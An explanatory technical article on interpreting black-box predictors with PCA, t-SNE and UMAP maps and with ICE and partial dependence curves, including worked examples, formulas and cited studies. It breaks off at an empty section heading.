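# Dimensionality reduction and individual conditional expectation plots for interpreting black-box predictors, and where they fail in high dimensions

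## Black-box predictors and two ways to picture them

People use dimensionality reduction and individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots to understand machine-learning models whose rules they cannot read. Dimensionality reduction turns data with many measurements per case into a two-dimensional scatter plot, where similar cases should appear near each other. An ICE plot shows how the model's prediction for each case changes when one measurement changes and the others stay fixed. Both rely on visual inspection, which works well in two dimensions and badly in more. Many data sets now have hundreds, thousands or millions of measurements per case, and researchers disagree about how much people can still learn by looking at them.

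### Predictors, features and black boxes

Suppose an estate agent keeps a table of past house sales, with one row per house and columns for the price and for properties such as size, location and year of construction. Every column except the price is a *feature*. The table has *n* rows, or data points, and *p* features. A learning algorithm uses the table to fit a rule that predicts a price from a list of feature values, adjusting the rule until its predictions are close to the recorded prices. The fitted rule is a *predictor*, written *f*, and *f*(*x*) is its prediction for a house with feature values *x*. The predictor returns a price for any list of feature values, including combinations that no real house would have.

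Some predictors are simple enough for anyone to read, such as a rule that prices a house at 150,000, plus 100,000 if it is big, plus 50,000 if the location is good. Accurate predictors tend to be longer. For house prices, *Interpretable house price prediction using a collection of local ML models* (2022) ranks gradient boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, as the state of the art in accuracy, but says such models are often hard to interpret. Neural networks are even harder to interpret. A network passes the features through successive layers of units. Each unit produces a number, its *activation*, and the activations of one layer form a vector that feeds the next layer. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, and no human can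 follow them all.

A *black box* is a predictor whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose rule they cannot see. Cynthia Rudin writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a predictor can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in parole and bail decisions.

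### Additive predictors and interactions

Length is only part of what makes a rule hard to read. In another chapter, *Feature Interaction*, Molnar describes two toy predictors of house prices that each use two features and differ in a single number.

| Location | Size | Prediction, additive | Prediction, with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | big | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| good | small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
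| bad | big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| bad | small | 150,000 | 150,000 |

With the additive predictor, going from small to big adds 100,000 whatever the location, and going from bad to good adds 50,000 whatever the size. In general a predictor is *additive* when it is a sum of separate functions of its features. Write *b* = 1 for a big house and *g* = 1 for a good location, and 0 otherwise. Then the general form and the toy case are:

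$$
\begin{aligned}
f(x) &= c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p) \\
f(b, g) &= 150{,}000 + 100{,}000\,b + 50{,}000\,g
\end{aligned}
$$

Changing the 300,000 to 400,000 breaks this. Extra size now adds 200,000 in a good location and 100,000 in a bad one, so nobody can state "the effect of size" without mentioning location. That is an *interaction*: the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another. The formula needs a term that contains both features:

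$$
\begin{aligned}
f(x_1, x_2) &= c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2) \\
f(b, g) &= 150{,}000 + 100{,}000\,b + 50{,}000\,g + 100{,}000\,b\,g
\end{aligned}
$$

Interactions between features are common. *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, part of the documentation for the software package shapiq, describes two otherwise similar houses near the ocean, one close to San Francisco at $454,000 and one far from any major hotspot at $210,000. Neither longitude nor latitude alone explains the gap, because it takes both to specify a location.

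An additive predictor is much easier to understand from plots than one whose features interact. If it has 1,000 features, then 1,000 curves, one per feature, describe it completely apart from the constant. If the features interact, those curves may leave out most of what matters. There are 499,500 pairs of features that could interact, and many more triples.

### Maps and curves

A *map* is the scatter plot that dimensionality reduction produces. An algorithm places each data point as a dot on a plane to preserve a chosen property of the original data. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps as much variance as a linear projection onto a plane can, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep near neighbours close together. The viewer then colours the dots, for instance by prediction, and looks for patterns.

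A map can be made from the features themselves or from a network's activations. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied networks that had learned to play Atari video games. They recorded the 512 activations of the network's last layer for each of 120,000 game states, reduced the 512 dimensions to 50 with PCA, and plotted the result with t-SNE. They coloured the dots by the network's estimate of future reward, or by facts extracted by hand, such as the player's position and the number of lives left. Clicking on a dot showed the game screen for that state.

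One of their examples, the game Seaquest, suggests why activations can be worth mapping. When the submarine surfaces, it refills its air if it has a rescued diver on board and loses a life if it doesn't. Only a few pixels show the diver, so two screens can look almost identical but call for opposite actions. A map of the raw pixels would probably put those screens side by side, whereas a map of the activations could separate them if the network had learned the difference.

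To draw a curve plot, we raise the size of one house in steps, keep its other features fixed, run *f* at each step and join up the predictions. The line for one house is an *ICE curve*, and the average of the lines for all houses is a *partial dependence plot*. In the table with the interaction, the line for a good location climbs from 200,000 to 400,000 and the line for a bad one from 150,000 to 250,000. Their average rises by 150,000, which is wrong for every house in the table. With the additive predictor, the two lines are parallel, so their average rises by the same amount as each line.

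The two kinds of picture are useful for different questions, at least in principle. A map is meant to show which cases are alike, either in the data or in the network's activations. But each dot represents a case as it stands, so the map doesn't show how the prediction would change if a house gained a room. A curve does show this, for one feature at a time. It doesn't show which houses resemble one another, or whether a house with the altered size and the old values of everything else could exist. Anyone allowed to run a secret predictor on chosen inputs can draw curves for it, while a map of activations requires access to the network's internals.

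### Data, predictor and process

A reader may use these plots to learn about the *data*, the *predictor* or the *data-generating process*. The data are the rows in the table, the predictor is the rule an algorithm fitted to them, and the data-generating process is whatever produced them, such as buyers, sellers and mortgage rates in the case of house prices. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014), which introduced ICE plots, describes two mindsets for a researcher who sees ICE curves with different shapes. If the researcher will use the predictor *f* to make future predictions, the differences matter because they will affect those predictions. If the researcher wants to know whether the interaction that the differing shapes indicate also exists in the data-generating process, the paper proposes a separate statistical test.

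It is easy to confuse the two questions. Parr and Wilson (2019), in *Technical Report*, fitted a random forest (an average over many decision trees), gradient boosted trees, a linear regression and a neural network to predict rent from 10,000 records of New York apartments. For each model, they drew the partial dependence plot of rent against the number of bathrooms. The curves were starkly different, even though the data and plotting method were the same. The tree-based predictors produced staircases, while the linear regression produced a straight line, the only shape a plain linear regression can produce.

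Each of those plots accurately shows how its own predictor behaves, but not necessarily how the rental market does. An analyst who had only the regression plot might report that every additional bathroom adds the same amount to the rent, but the method produces a straight line whatever the data. In the raw data, rent does rise roughly in proportion to the number of bathrooms, but apartments with more bathrooms also tend to have more bedrooms, so a plot of that data combines the two effects. A more accurate predictor would not necessarily lead the analyst to the right interpretation, since several predictors can be about equally accurate and still support different ones. Molnar's *Methods Overview* calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one killing.

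A fact about the data can also be mistaken for a fact about the predictor. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear predictor of death within five years to survey records of 25,535 people. Its inputs were age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then divided the predictions among the features using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out credit. Of the two common versions, the one that spreads credit over correlated features assigned some to body mass index. The other assigned it none, because it credits only the features that *f* uses.

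Chen and colleagues think the choice between the two versions depends on the purpose. An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan needs to know what the bank's own predictor responds to. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response uses a predictor to learn about the biology. In their simulation with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined the response, spreading the credit recovered more of the 40. Purpose seems to matter for plots too, since no one can call a plot misleading until it is clear what the plot is meant to describe.

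A predictor can even match its data and still mislead about the process that produced them. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount a well-known case in which a medical risk model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of complications because hospitals had been treating them aggressively and the model's inputs did not include that treatment. A curve plot would have correctly shown the lower risk the model predicted, but a doctor who concluded from it that asthma patients needed less care would have endangered them.

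Published research contains many such mistakes. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, two popular methods that score each feature's contribution to a prediction. In 42% of them, the researchers drew conclusions about the data from scores that describe the model. In the paper's simulations, where the true relationship was linear, the scores often failed to match even the direction of the true effects, and the match got worse as the number of features grew. These results concern numerical scores, so the 42% figure does not apply to maps and curves, but people reading a plot are at least as tempted to make the same mistake.

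### Four views

Opinion on what to do about all this falls roughly into four camps, and some people have a foot in more than one.

The defenders of maps include de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), whose review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* has 21 authors, several of whom developed the methods. They compare a map to a microscope or telescope because it can reveal things nobody was looking for, such as duplicated samples or a cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. They say researchers should then check these findings by other means. They also admit that the immediacy of a picture is a danger, because a false visual impression is hard to shake off.

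Goldstein and colleagues accept that an average curve can hide what a predictor does, so they draw the individual curves that are averaged to produce it. Plotting a predictor's behavior as curves is well established in applied work. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) lists partial dependence plots among the most popular techniques, and Padmanabhan and colleagues teach both partial dependence and ICE plots to clinical researchers, with warnings about correlated features and overcrowded plots.

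Critics of these visual methods raise different objections. Some stress the unavoidable distortions from flattening data into a map. De Bodt and colleagues report that two of these critics, Chari and Pachter, have compared such maps to art. Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch, in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), object to methods that change one feature and leave the others alone. If the features depend on one another, such methods push the predictor into *extrapolation*, where it must make predictions for unrealistic inputs, such as a one-bedroom apartment with five bathrooms. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should fit a predictor they can read instead of explaining a black box. An explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make it redundant, she argues, so any explanation must be wrong somewhere. Her argument has less force against an ICE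 curve than against a simplified stand-in for *f*, because the curve consists of actual outputs of *f*, though it covers little of *f*.

The remaining camp would let an algorithm choose what to look at. In 2008, the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed the H-statistic, which measures how much of the variation in predictions comes from features acting jointly. Molnar recommends computing such statistics first and then plotting the interactions of interest. When he did this for a predictor of penguins' sex, body mass had the strongest interactions, mostly with bill depth and species, which left a couple of plots to draw. On this view, people can learn from a few plots but cannot look through half a million. But they have to trust the ranking, and correlated features can inflate the H-statistic because it is built on partial dependence.

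## The case for linear maps: principal component analysis

PCA is the oldest of the common map-making methods. Karl Pearson published the idea in 1901 and Harold Hotelling developed it in 1933. The earliest two-dimensional PCA map that de Bodt and colleagues could find dates from 1960 and plots 48 turtles by their shell measurements. The method is *linear*, meaning each coordinate of a dot is a weighted sum of the features. Its supporters like it largely because anyone can look up the weights and see what an axis measures.

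### The algorithm

PCA works on the features alone. In the house table, it ignores both the recorded prices and the predictor. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) set out the method in *Principal component analysis*. For features in different units, it has four steps:

1. Centre and scale. Subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that every feature has mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Form the covariance matrix. For standardised features, this is a *p* × *p* table of correlations, with 1s on the diagonal.
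3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of that matrix. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor.
4. Project. Use the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as weights, and compute two weighted sums for each data point. These are the coordinates of its dot.

In symbols, with *i* for the data point, *j* for the feature and *k* for the axis:

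$$
\begin{aligned}
z_{ij} &= \frac{x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j}{s_j}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n-1} Z^{\top} Z \\
R\,a_k &= \lambda_k a_k, \qquad t_{ik} = \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_{kj}\, z_{ij}
\end{aligned}
$$

Each new axis is a *principal component*. The weights *a* are its *loadings* and the coordinates *t* are its *scores*.

PCA finds the weights *a* that maximise the variance of the scores. Doubling all the weights would increase the variance without changing the direction of the axis, so PCA fixes the length of *a* at 1. The variance of the scores is *a*ᵀ*Ra*, and maximising it under that condition gives *Ra* = λ*a*, so the weights must be an eigenvector of *R*. Each eigenvalue equals the variance of the scores along its axis. Standardised features have a total variance of *p*, so an axis with eigenvalue λ keeps a share λ/*p* of it.

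Suppose the only features are house size and number of rooms, and their correlation is 0.8. The matrix and its two solutions are:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}
= 1.8 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},
\qquad
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}
= 0.2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}
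$$

Dividing each vector by √2 gives it length 1, so the loadings are 0.71 and 0.71 on one axis and 0.71 and −0.71 on the other. The axis with eigenvalue 1.8 adds size and rooms, so it measures how big a house is overall, and it keeps 1.8/2 = 90% of the variance. The other axis subtracts rooms from size, so it measures how roomy a house is for its number of rooms. A house 1.5 standard deviations above average in size and 0.5 above in rooms scores (1.5 + 0.5)/√2 = 1.41 for bigness and (1.5 − 0.5)/√2 = 0.71 for roominess.

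Analysts can skip the scaling in step 1 when all the features share a unit, but skipping it changes the result. Settanni and Srai (2025), in *It’s a long way to the top (if you wanna biplot)*, work through a table of six points and two features with variances of 19 and 3. Without scaling, the leading axis has loadings of 0.94 and 0.34, so it mostly follows the feature with the larger variance. With scaling, both loadings would be 0.71. If house size is in square feet, an unscaled map mostly shows size.

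### The biplot

A *biplot* adds an arrow for each feature to the map. Two arrows point the same way if their features rise together, sit at right angles if the features are uncorrelated, and point in opposite directions if one feature rises as the other falls. If the arrows are scaled correctly and the plot keeps all the components, the cosine of the angle between two arrows exactly equals the correlation. In the two-feature example, the arrows for size and rooms are 37 degrees apart, and the cosine of 37 degrees is 0.8. To see roughly how large a house is, a reader can drop a perpendicular from its dot to the size arrow.

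With more than two features, all of this becomes approximate, and the approximation is good only if the two axes keep most of the variance. In Jolliffe and Cadima's example, which has nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, two axes keep over 95% of it. On the first axis all nine loadings have the same sign, so it measures overall size. The second contrasts the three length measurements with the six for height and width, so it measures shape. On the map, a compact group of teeth separates from a looser one, and the compact group probably belongs to a single species. Three arrows in the biplot almost coincide, and the correlations between those three measurements are indeed all at least 0.944.

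Software packages scale the arrows differently. Some draw the raw loadings, which in the two-feature example would put the arrows at 90 degrees, as if size and rooms were unrelated. Settanni and Srai compared implementations in R and found that the textbook relationships rarely held without caveats. A biplot is hard to read safely unless its caption gives the scaling.

### How much variance two axes keep

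The 90% in the example depends on the correlation. If *p* standardised features are all uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and any two axes keep 2/*p* of the variance. That is 20% for ten features, 2% for a hundred and 0.2% for a thousand. Real features are usually correlated, so real maps keep more than this, but the share can still be very small. The most extreme case in the table below comes from *Genes mirror geography within Europe* (Novembre, Johnson and colleagues, 2008).

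| Data | Features | Variance kept by two axes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil teeth | 9 | 95.5% | Jolliffe and Cadima |
| Winter air pressure, Northern Hemisphere | 1,008 | 34% | Jolliffe and Cadima |
| Wikipedia paragraphs, as vectors from a language model | 768 | 6.6% | de Bodt and colleagues |
| Human genotypes, worldwide | 54,000 | 5.8% | de Bodt and colleagues |
| Human genotypes, Europe | 197,146 | 0.45% | Novembre and colleagues |

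One of the best-known PCA maps, made from European genetic data, keeps only 0.45% of the variance. Novembre and colleagues plotted 1,387 people by their DNA, and the result resembled a map of Europe, with recognisable Iberian and Italian peninsulas. The first axis accounted for 71% of the variation in latitude and the second for 72% of the variation in longitude. For populations with more than six people in the sample, the two coordinates were enough to place half the people within 310 km of their reported origin. The map keeps so little of the variance because most genetic variation between people is unrelated to geography. The geographic part is tiny at any one site in the genome, but it is spread across many thousands of sites, and PCA combines them in a weighted sum.

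The share of variance that two axes keep also depends on the number of data points. A table with *n* rows has at most *n* − 1 components with any variance, so when there are fewer rows than features, the first two components must keep at least 2/(*n* − 1) of the total. Jolliffe and Cadima mention a genomics data set with 59 samples and 21,225 features, where two axes would keep at least 3.4% of the variance even if every number were random. For the 1,387 Europeans the minimum is 0.14%, and the map kept about three times as much. A share of variance is hard to interpret without comparing it with what noise would give. Jolliffe and Cadima also warn that when features far outnumber data points, the components of a sample may bear little resemblance to those of the population it came from.

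### Looking at a predictor on a PCA map

To use the map on a predictor, an analyst colours each dot by *f*(*x*) or by the size of the error, the gap between the predicted and recorded price. If the large errors gather at the right-hand edge and the horizontal axis has high loadings for size, rooms and bathrooms, *f* may do badly on big houses. The analyst can test this by computing the average error for big houses directly. De Bodt and colleagues also recommend colouring by individual features, and by information not included in the features, such as where or when someone collected the data.

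The loadings show which features move together in the data, but not which of them *f* uses. If size, rooms and bathrooms all have high loadings on an axis and the predictions rise along it, *f* may be using all three or just one. The dots would be in the same places for any predictor, since only their colours depend on *f*.

Within these limits, PCA has several advantages. Because each axis is an explicit formula, an analyst can place a new house on an old map by computing two sums. The calculation has no random starting point, so two people with the same table and the same scaling get the same map, except that it may be mirrored because the signs of the loadings are arbitrary. Projection can shrink the distance between two points but can't increase it, so two houses differ by at least the distance between their dots on the map. In de Bodt and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four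 data sets, PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to preserve all pairwise distances, did best at keeping the overall pattern of distances.

Dots close together are less informative, because the houses may differ along an axis that the map leaves out. In de Bodt and colleagues' map of worldwide genotypes, one population overlaps with others on the first two axes but separates from them on the third. Plotting more pairs of axes helps, but 10 axes make 45 pairs.

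PCA usually keeps distant outliers distant, because an extreme row adds so much variance that a leading axis tends to point towards it. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), PCA kept most of 50 fraudulent users apart from 5,000 ordinary ones, while t-SNE mixed the two groups. The same sensitivity to outliers means that a few typing errors can determine the axes, so statisticians have developed robust versions of PCA that try to separate gross errors from the general pattern.

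The explicit formulas also become less useful as the number of features grows, because an axis with a thousand loadings may be harder to name than one with nine. *Sparse* versions of PCA set many loadings to exactly zero but explain less of the variance. In the air-pressure data, this reduced the first axis's share of the variance from 21% to 17%, but left the axis dominated by one recognisable pattern, the north–south pressure difference over the Atlantic.

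### Low-variance directions that matter

The main objection to using PCA to understand predictors is that it keeps the directions in which the features vary most, but *f* may depend on directions in which they vary less. Ian Jolliffe made this point about regression in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (1982). At the time, several textbooks recommended replacing the features with their principal components and dropping those with little variance. The reason given in one was that such components were unlikely to matter because nature is "tricky, but not downright mean".

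Jolliffe gave four examples in which components with low variance were important for prediction. The clearest concerns the height of the cloud base, which airports need to predict. This height depends on humidity, which near the ground is reflected in the difference between the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the air would be saturated. The two temperatures rise and fall together, so their sum has a large variance and their difference a small one. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966–73, the last component was roughly this difference. It held 0.4% of the variance and was easily the best predictor of cloud height. In another example, which concerned the onset date of the Indian monsoon, the last of ten components held under 1% of the variance but was the third most important predictor.

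The house example can be made to fail in the same way. Add a third standardised feature, distance from the station, uncorrelated with size and rooms. The eigenvalues are now 1.8 for bigness, 1 for distance and 0.2 for roominess. A two-axis map shows bigness and distance, keeps 2.8/3 = 93% of the variance and drops roominess. Now suppose buyers pay for large rooms, and the predictor has learned this rule:

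$$
f(x) = 300{,}000 + 50{,}000\,(z_{\text{size}} - z_{\text{rooms}})
$$

All four houses below are at an average distance from the station.

| House | Size | Rooms | Position on the bigness axis | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 350,000 |
| B | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 250,000 |
| C | +1.5 | +1.5 | +2.12 | 300,000 |
| D | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.12 | 300,000 |

Houses A and B are plotted at the same point, although their predictions differ by 100,000. Houses C and D are plotted far apart but have the same prediction. The map keeps 93% of the variance in the features but none of the variation in *f*.

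Four examples can't establish how often this happens. Jolliffe thought it might be rather common, but acknowledged that in the two best-known earlier examples only the high-variance components had seemed to matter. The logical point holds however often it happens. *A note on the variance in principal component regression* (van der Veen, 2023) derives the error caused by leaving out a component and finds that its size depends on how that component relates to the outcome, which the eigenvalues don't measure.

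In the house example, colouring the map by prediction would produce thoroughly mixed colours, a sign that the map is missing a direction the predictor uses. The colours wouldn't show which direction, though. A simple remedy is to check how strongly every component, including the last ones, correlates with the predictions, and to plot those with strong correlations. As Jolliffe pointed out, Hotelling said in 1957 that even the smallest component could be important.

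### Maps that use the target as well

Another remedy is to build the target, meaning whatever the predictor is supposed to predict, into the choice of axes. *Principal covariates regression* does this with a single dial. Helfrecht, Cersonsky and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Property Maps with Kernel Principal Covariates Regression*, describe it as a method between PCA and linear regression. It chooses the weights *P* that make the following sum as small as possible:

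$$
\ell = \alpha\,\lVert X - X P P^{\top} \rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\lVert Y - X P B \rVert^2
$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the features *X* from the map coordinates *XP*. The second is the error in predicting the target *Y* from those coordinates, with *B* as the regression weights. At α = 1 the method is ordinary PCA, and at α = 0 it minimizes only the prediction error.

In the house example, let *Y* be the standardised predictions of *f*. The method then ranks each direction by α times its variance, plus 1 − α for the roominess direction because *f* varies along it. At α = 0.5 the values are 0.9 for bigness, 0.6 for roominess and 0.5 for distance, so roominess replaces distance on the map.

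Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to classifiers, which sort cases into classes, in *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems*. They replaced *Y* with the scores a trained classifier gives to each class, because class labels are arbitrary numbers. The map therefore depends on which classifier is used. To judge a map, they trained a simple linear classifier on its two coordinates and tested it on data held back from training.

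PCA did well when the classes followed the main variation in the data. For 769 X-ray spectra of sulphur compounds, its map separated the oxidation states of sulphur perfectly. Accuracy in predicting whether the sulphur belonged to an aromatic ring, a property that cuts across the other classes, was 48% with the same map and 77% with the target-aware map. In a set of molecules where about 3% were toxic by the chosen test, the classifier using the PCA map labelled every molecule non-toxic, while lowering α made the toxic ones distinguishable.

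Their study of 4,916 inorganic materials comes closest to Jolliffe's objection. The classifier distinguished metals from non-metals using 136 properties of the constituent elements. Electronegativity and ionisation energy correlated strongly with the first PCA axis but only weakly or moderately with the first axis of the target-aware map. An analyst who used the PCA loadings as a guide to the classifier would have picked the wrong properties. The comparison used nonlinear versions of both methods, built on similarities between materials, so the axes were not weighted sums of the features and Jorgensen and colleagues had to interpret them through correlations.

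These maps require more judgement than PCA. The analyst has to choose α, and a map designed to separate classes will tend to show them as separate, so the test on held-back data is essential. De Bodt and colleagues note that separating given classes can conflict with representing the data faithfully.

A related approach uses the predictor's slopes and needs no recorded outcomes. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) computes the gradient of *f* (its slope with respect to each feature) at many points and finds the directions along which *f* changes most on average. These directions are again eigenvectors, but their eigenvalues measure change in *f* instead of spread in the data. If an eigenvalue is zero, *f* is constant along that direction, as *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014) explains. For the house predictor, only the roominess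 direction has a non-zero eigenvalue. The method suits smooth predictors such as many neural networks. It doesn't work directly on random forests or boosted trees, because their predictions change in steps and have a slope of zero almost everywhere.

A two-dimensional linear projection is still limited when it takes the target into account. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A linear classifier using all the pixels reached 92% accuracy, so the digits are largely separable by linear rules in the full space. But two linear axes were too few to separate all ten digits, even when the method used the labels. UMAP separated them far better without labels.

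## The case for nonlinear maps: t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE and the newer UMAP are *nonlinear*, meaning that their coordinates are not weighted sums of the features. Both start from a rough layout and move the points around the plane until near neighbours in the data are near neighbours on the map. The map can separate groups that a linear projection would draw on top of each other, but it lacks PCA's loadings and formula for placing new points.

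### The crowding problem

Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, drew 5,000 points from ten round, equally spaced groups in ten dimensions. The groups were well separated, but they overlapped heavily on a PCA map. Ten equally spaced centres spread out equally across nine dimensions, so any two axes keep only 2/9 of the variance between the groups. The typical distance between centres therefore shrinks to about 47% of its true value (the square root of 2/9), while each group stays as wide along both axes.

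A better choice of axes wouldn't help, because a plane has too little room around each point. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) point out in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* that ten dimensions have room for 11 points at equal distances from one another, while a plane has room for only three. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the available space by 4 in a plane and by 1,024 in ten dimensions. If a map gives close neighbours the right amount of space, it runs out of room for the many points at a moderate distance and must place them much too far away. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the *crowding problem*. When Coda and colleagues arranged their ten groups in a ring at roughly the true distances, the ring had room for about four of them.

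### t-SNE step by step

t-SNE avoids reproducing distances. It converts them to *affinities*, numbers that say how strongly two points count as neighbours, and looks for a layout with similar affinities. With *x* for a point in the data and *y* for its dot on the map, the definitions are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p_{j|i} &= \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n} \\
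q_{ij} &= \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}, \qquad C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The affinity of point *i* for point *j* follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve centred on *i*, and a point's affinities add up to 1. The curve's width σ differs from point to point. The user sets it indirectly by choosing a *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have. Formally, perplexity is 2^*H*, where *H* is the entropy of the point's affinities in bits. A point with equal affinity for *k* others, and none for the rest, has a perplexity of *k*.

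Suppose house A has three neighbours, B, C and D, at distances 1, 2 and 3. These are its affinities at three widths, rounded to two decimals:

| Width σ | Affinity for B | Affinity for C | Affinity for D | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 1.16 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| 2.00 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 2.8 |

If the user asks for a perplexity of 2, the algorithm searches for the width that gives it, which here is 1.16. Houses in crowded parts of the data get narrower widths than isolated ones. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggest a perplexity between 5 and 50, and most software defaults to 30. According to *Preserving global structure*, part of the documentation for the t-SNE package openTSNE, low values emphasise local structure and higher values better preserve the overall arrangement.

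Two points can have different affinities for each other. If B has many closer neighbours, its affinity for A may be only 0.05, although A's for B is 0.73. t-SNE averages the two and divides by *n*, which gives the pair a joint affinity of 0.39/*n*. This averaging also helps t-SNE place outliers. If all points shared one width, an outlier would have almost no affinity with any other point, and its dot could end up anywhere with little effect on the loss.

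t-SNE deals with crowding by replacing the Gaussian on the map with a Student-t curve, which falls off much more slowly. Suppose A's affinities alone determined the layout, and B's dot lay 0.5 from A's. With a Gaussian on the map too, as in the earlier method SNE, C's and D's dots would lie 1.2 and 1.8 from A's. With the Student-t curve, they would lie 1.7 and 4.8 away. Moderately distant points move much further out, which leaves gaps between groups.

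The cost *C* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities matches another. With this cost, t-SNE penalises separating neighbours much more than placing distant points together. A pair with a true affinity of 0.1 and a map affinity of 0.001 adds 0.46 to the cost. If the two values are swapped, the pair's own term is close to zero, and the mistake raises the cost only because it leaves less map affinity for other pairs.

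The algorithm reduces the cost by gradient descent, which moves every dot a small step in the direction that lowers *C* fastest and then repeats. With *r* for the distance between two dots on the map, each step moves dot *i* in proportion to:

$$
\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{p_{ij}}{1+r_{ij}^2}\,(y_j-y_i)\;-\;\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{q_{ij}}{1+r_{ij}^2}\,(y_j-y_i)
$$

The *p* part pulls neighbours together and the *q* part pushes all dots apart. In the early iterations, t-SNE multiplies every *p* by a constant, a step called *early exaggeration*. The original paper used a factor of 4 for 50 iterations, and current software typically uses 12 for 250. The stronger pull gathers similar points into tight clumps that can still move past one another. The factor then returns to 1 and the clumps spread out.

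### UMAP step by step

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from Riemannian geometry and algebraic topology, but they also describe it as drawing a weighted graph. UMAP links each point to its *k* nearest neighbours, 15 by default, and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. It then arranges the dots so that strong links are short:

$$
\begin{aligned}
v_{j|i} &= \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d_{ij}-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right), \qquad v_{ij}=v_{j|i}+v_{i|j}-v_{j|i}\,v_{i|j} \\
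w_{ij} &= \frac{1}{1+a\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2b}}, \qquad C=\sum_{\text{pairs}}\left[v\log\frac{v}{w}+(1-v)\log\frac{1-v}{1-w}\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *d* is the distance in the data and ρ is the distance to the point's nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The algorithm sets σ so that a point's weights add up to log₂ *k*. For house A with *k* = 3, ρ is 1 and the weights must add up to 1.58. This gives σ = 1.13 and weights of 1 for B, 0.41 for C and 0.17 for D.

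UMAP combines the two directed links between a pair of points by treating their weights as probabilities and computing the chance that at least one link exists. If A's weight for C is 0.41 and C's weight for A is 0.20, the combined weight is 0.41 + 0.20 − (0.41 × 0.20) ≈ 0.53.

UMAP minimises the *cross-entropy* between the weights *v* in the data and the closeness *w* on the map. The first term penalises long distances between linked points, and the second penalises short distances between unlinked ones. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the min-dist setting, which controls how tightly dots can pack. McInnes and colleagues call this setting essentially aesthetic. The number of neighbours matters more. When points were drawn uniformly at random from a cube, using few neighbours produced patterns that came only from random sampling.

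With 70,000 points there are about 2.4 billion pairs, nearly all of them unlinked. UMAP saves time by *negative sampling*. Each time it pulls a dot along a link, it pushes that dot away from a few randomly chosen others, five by default, and ignores the rest.

### From attraction to repulsion

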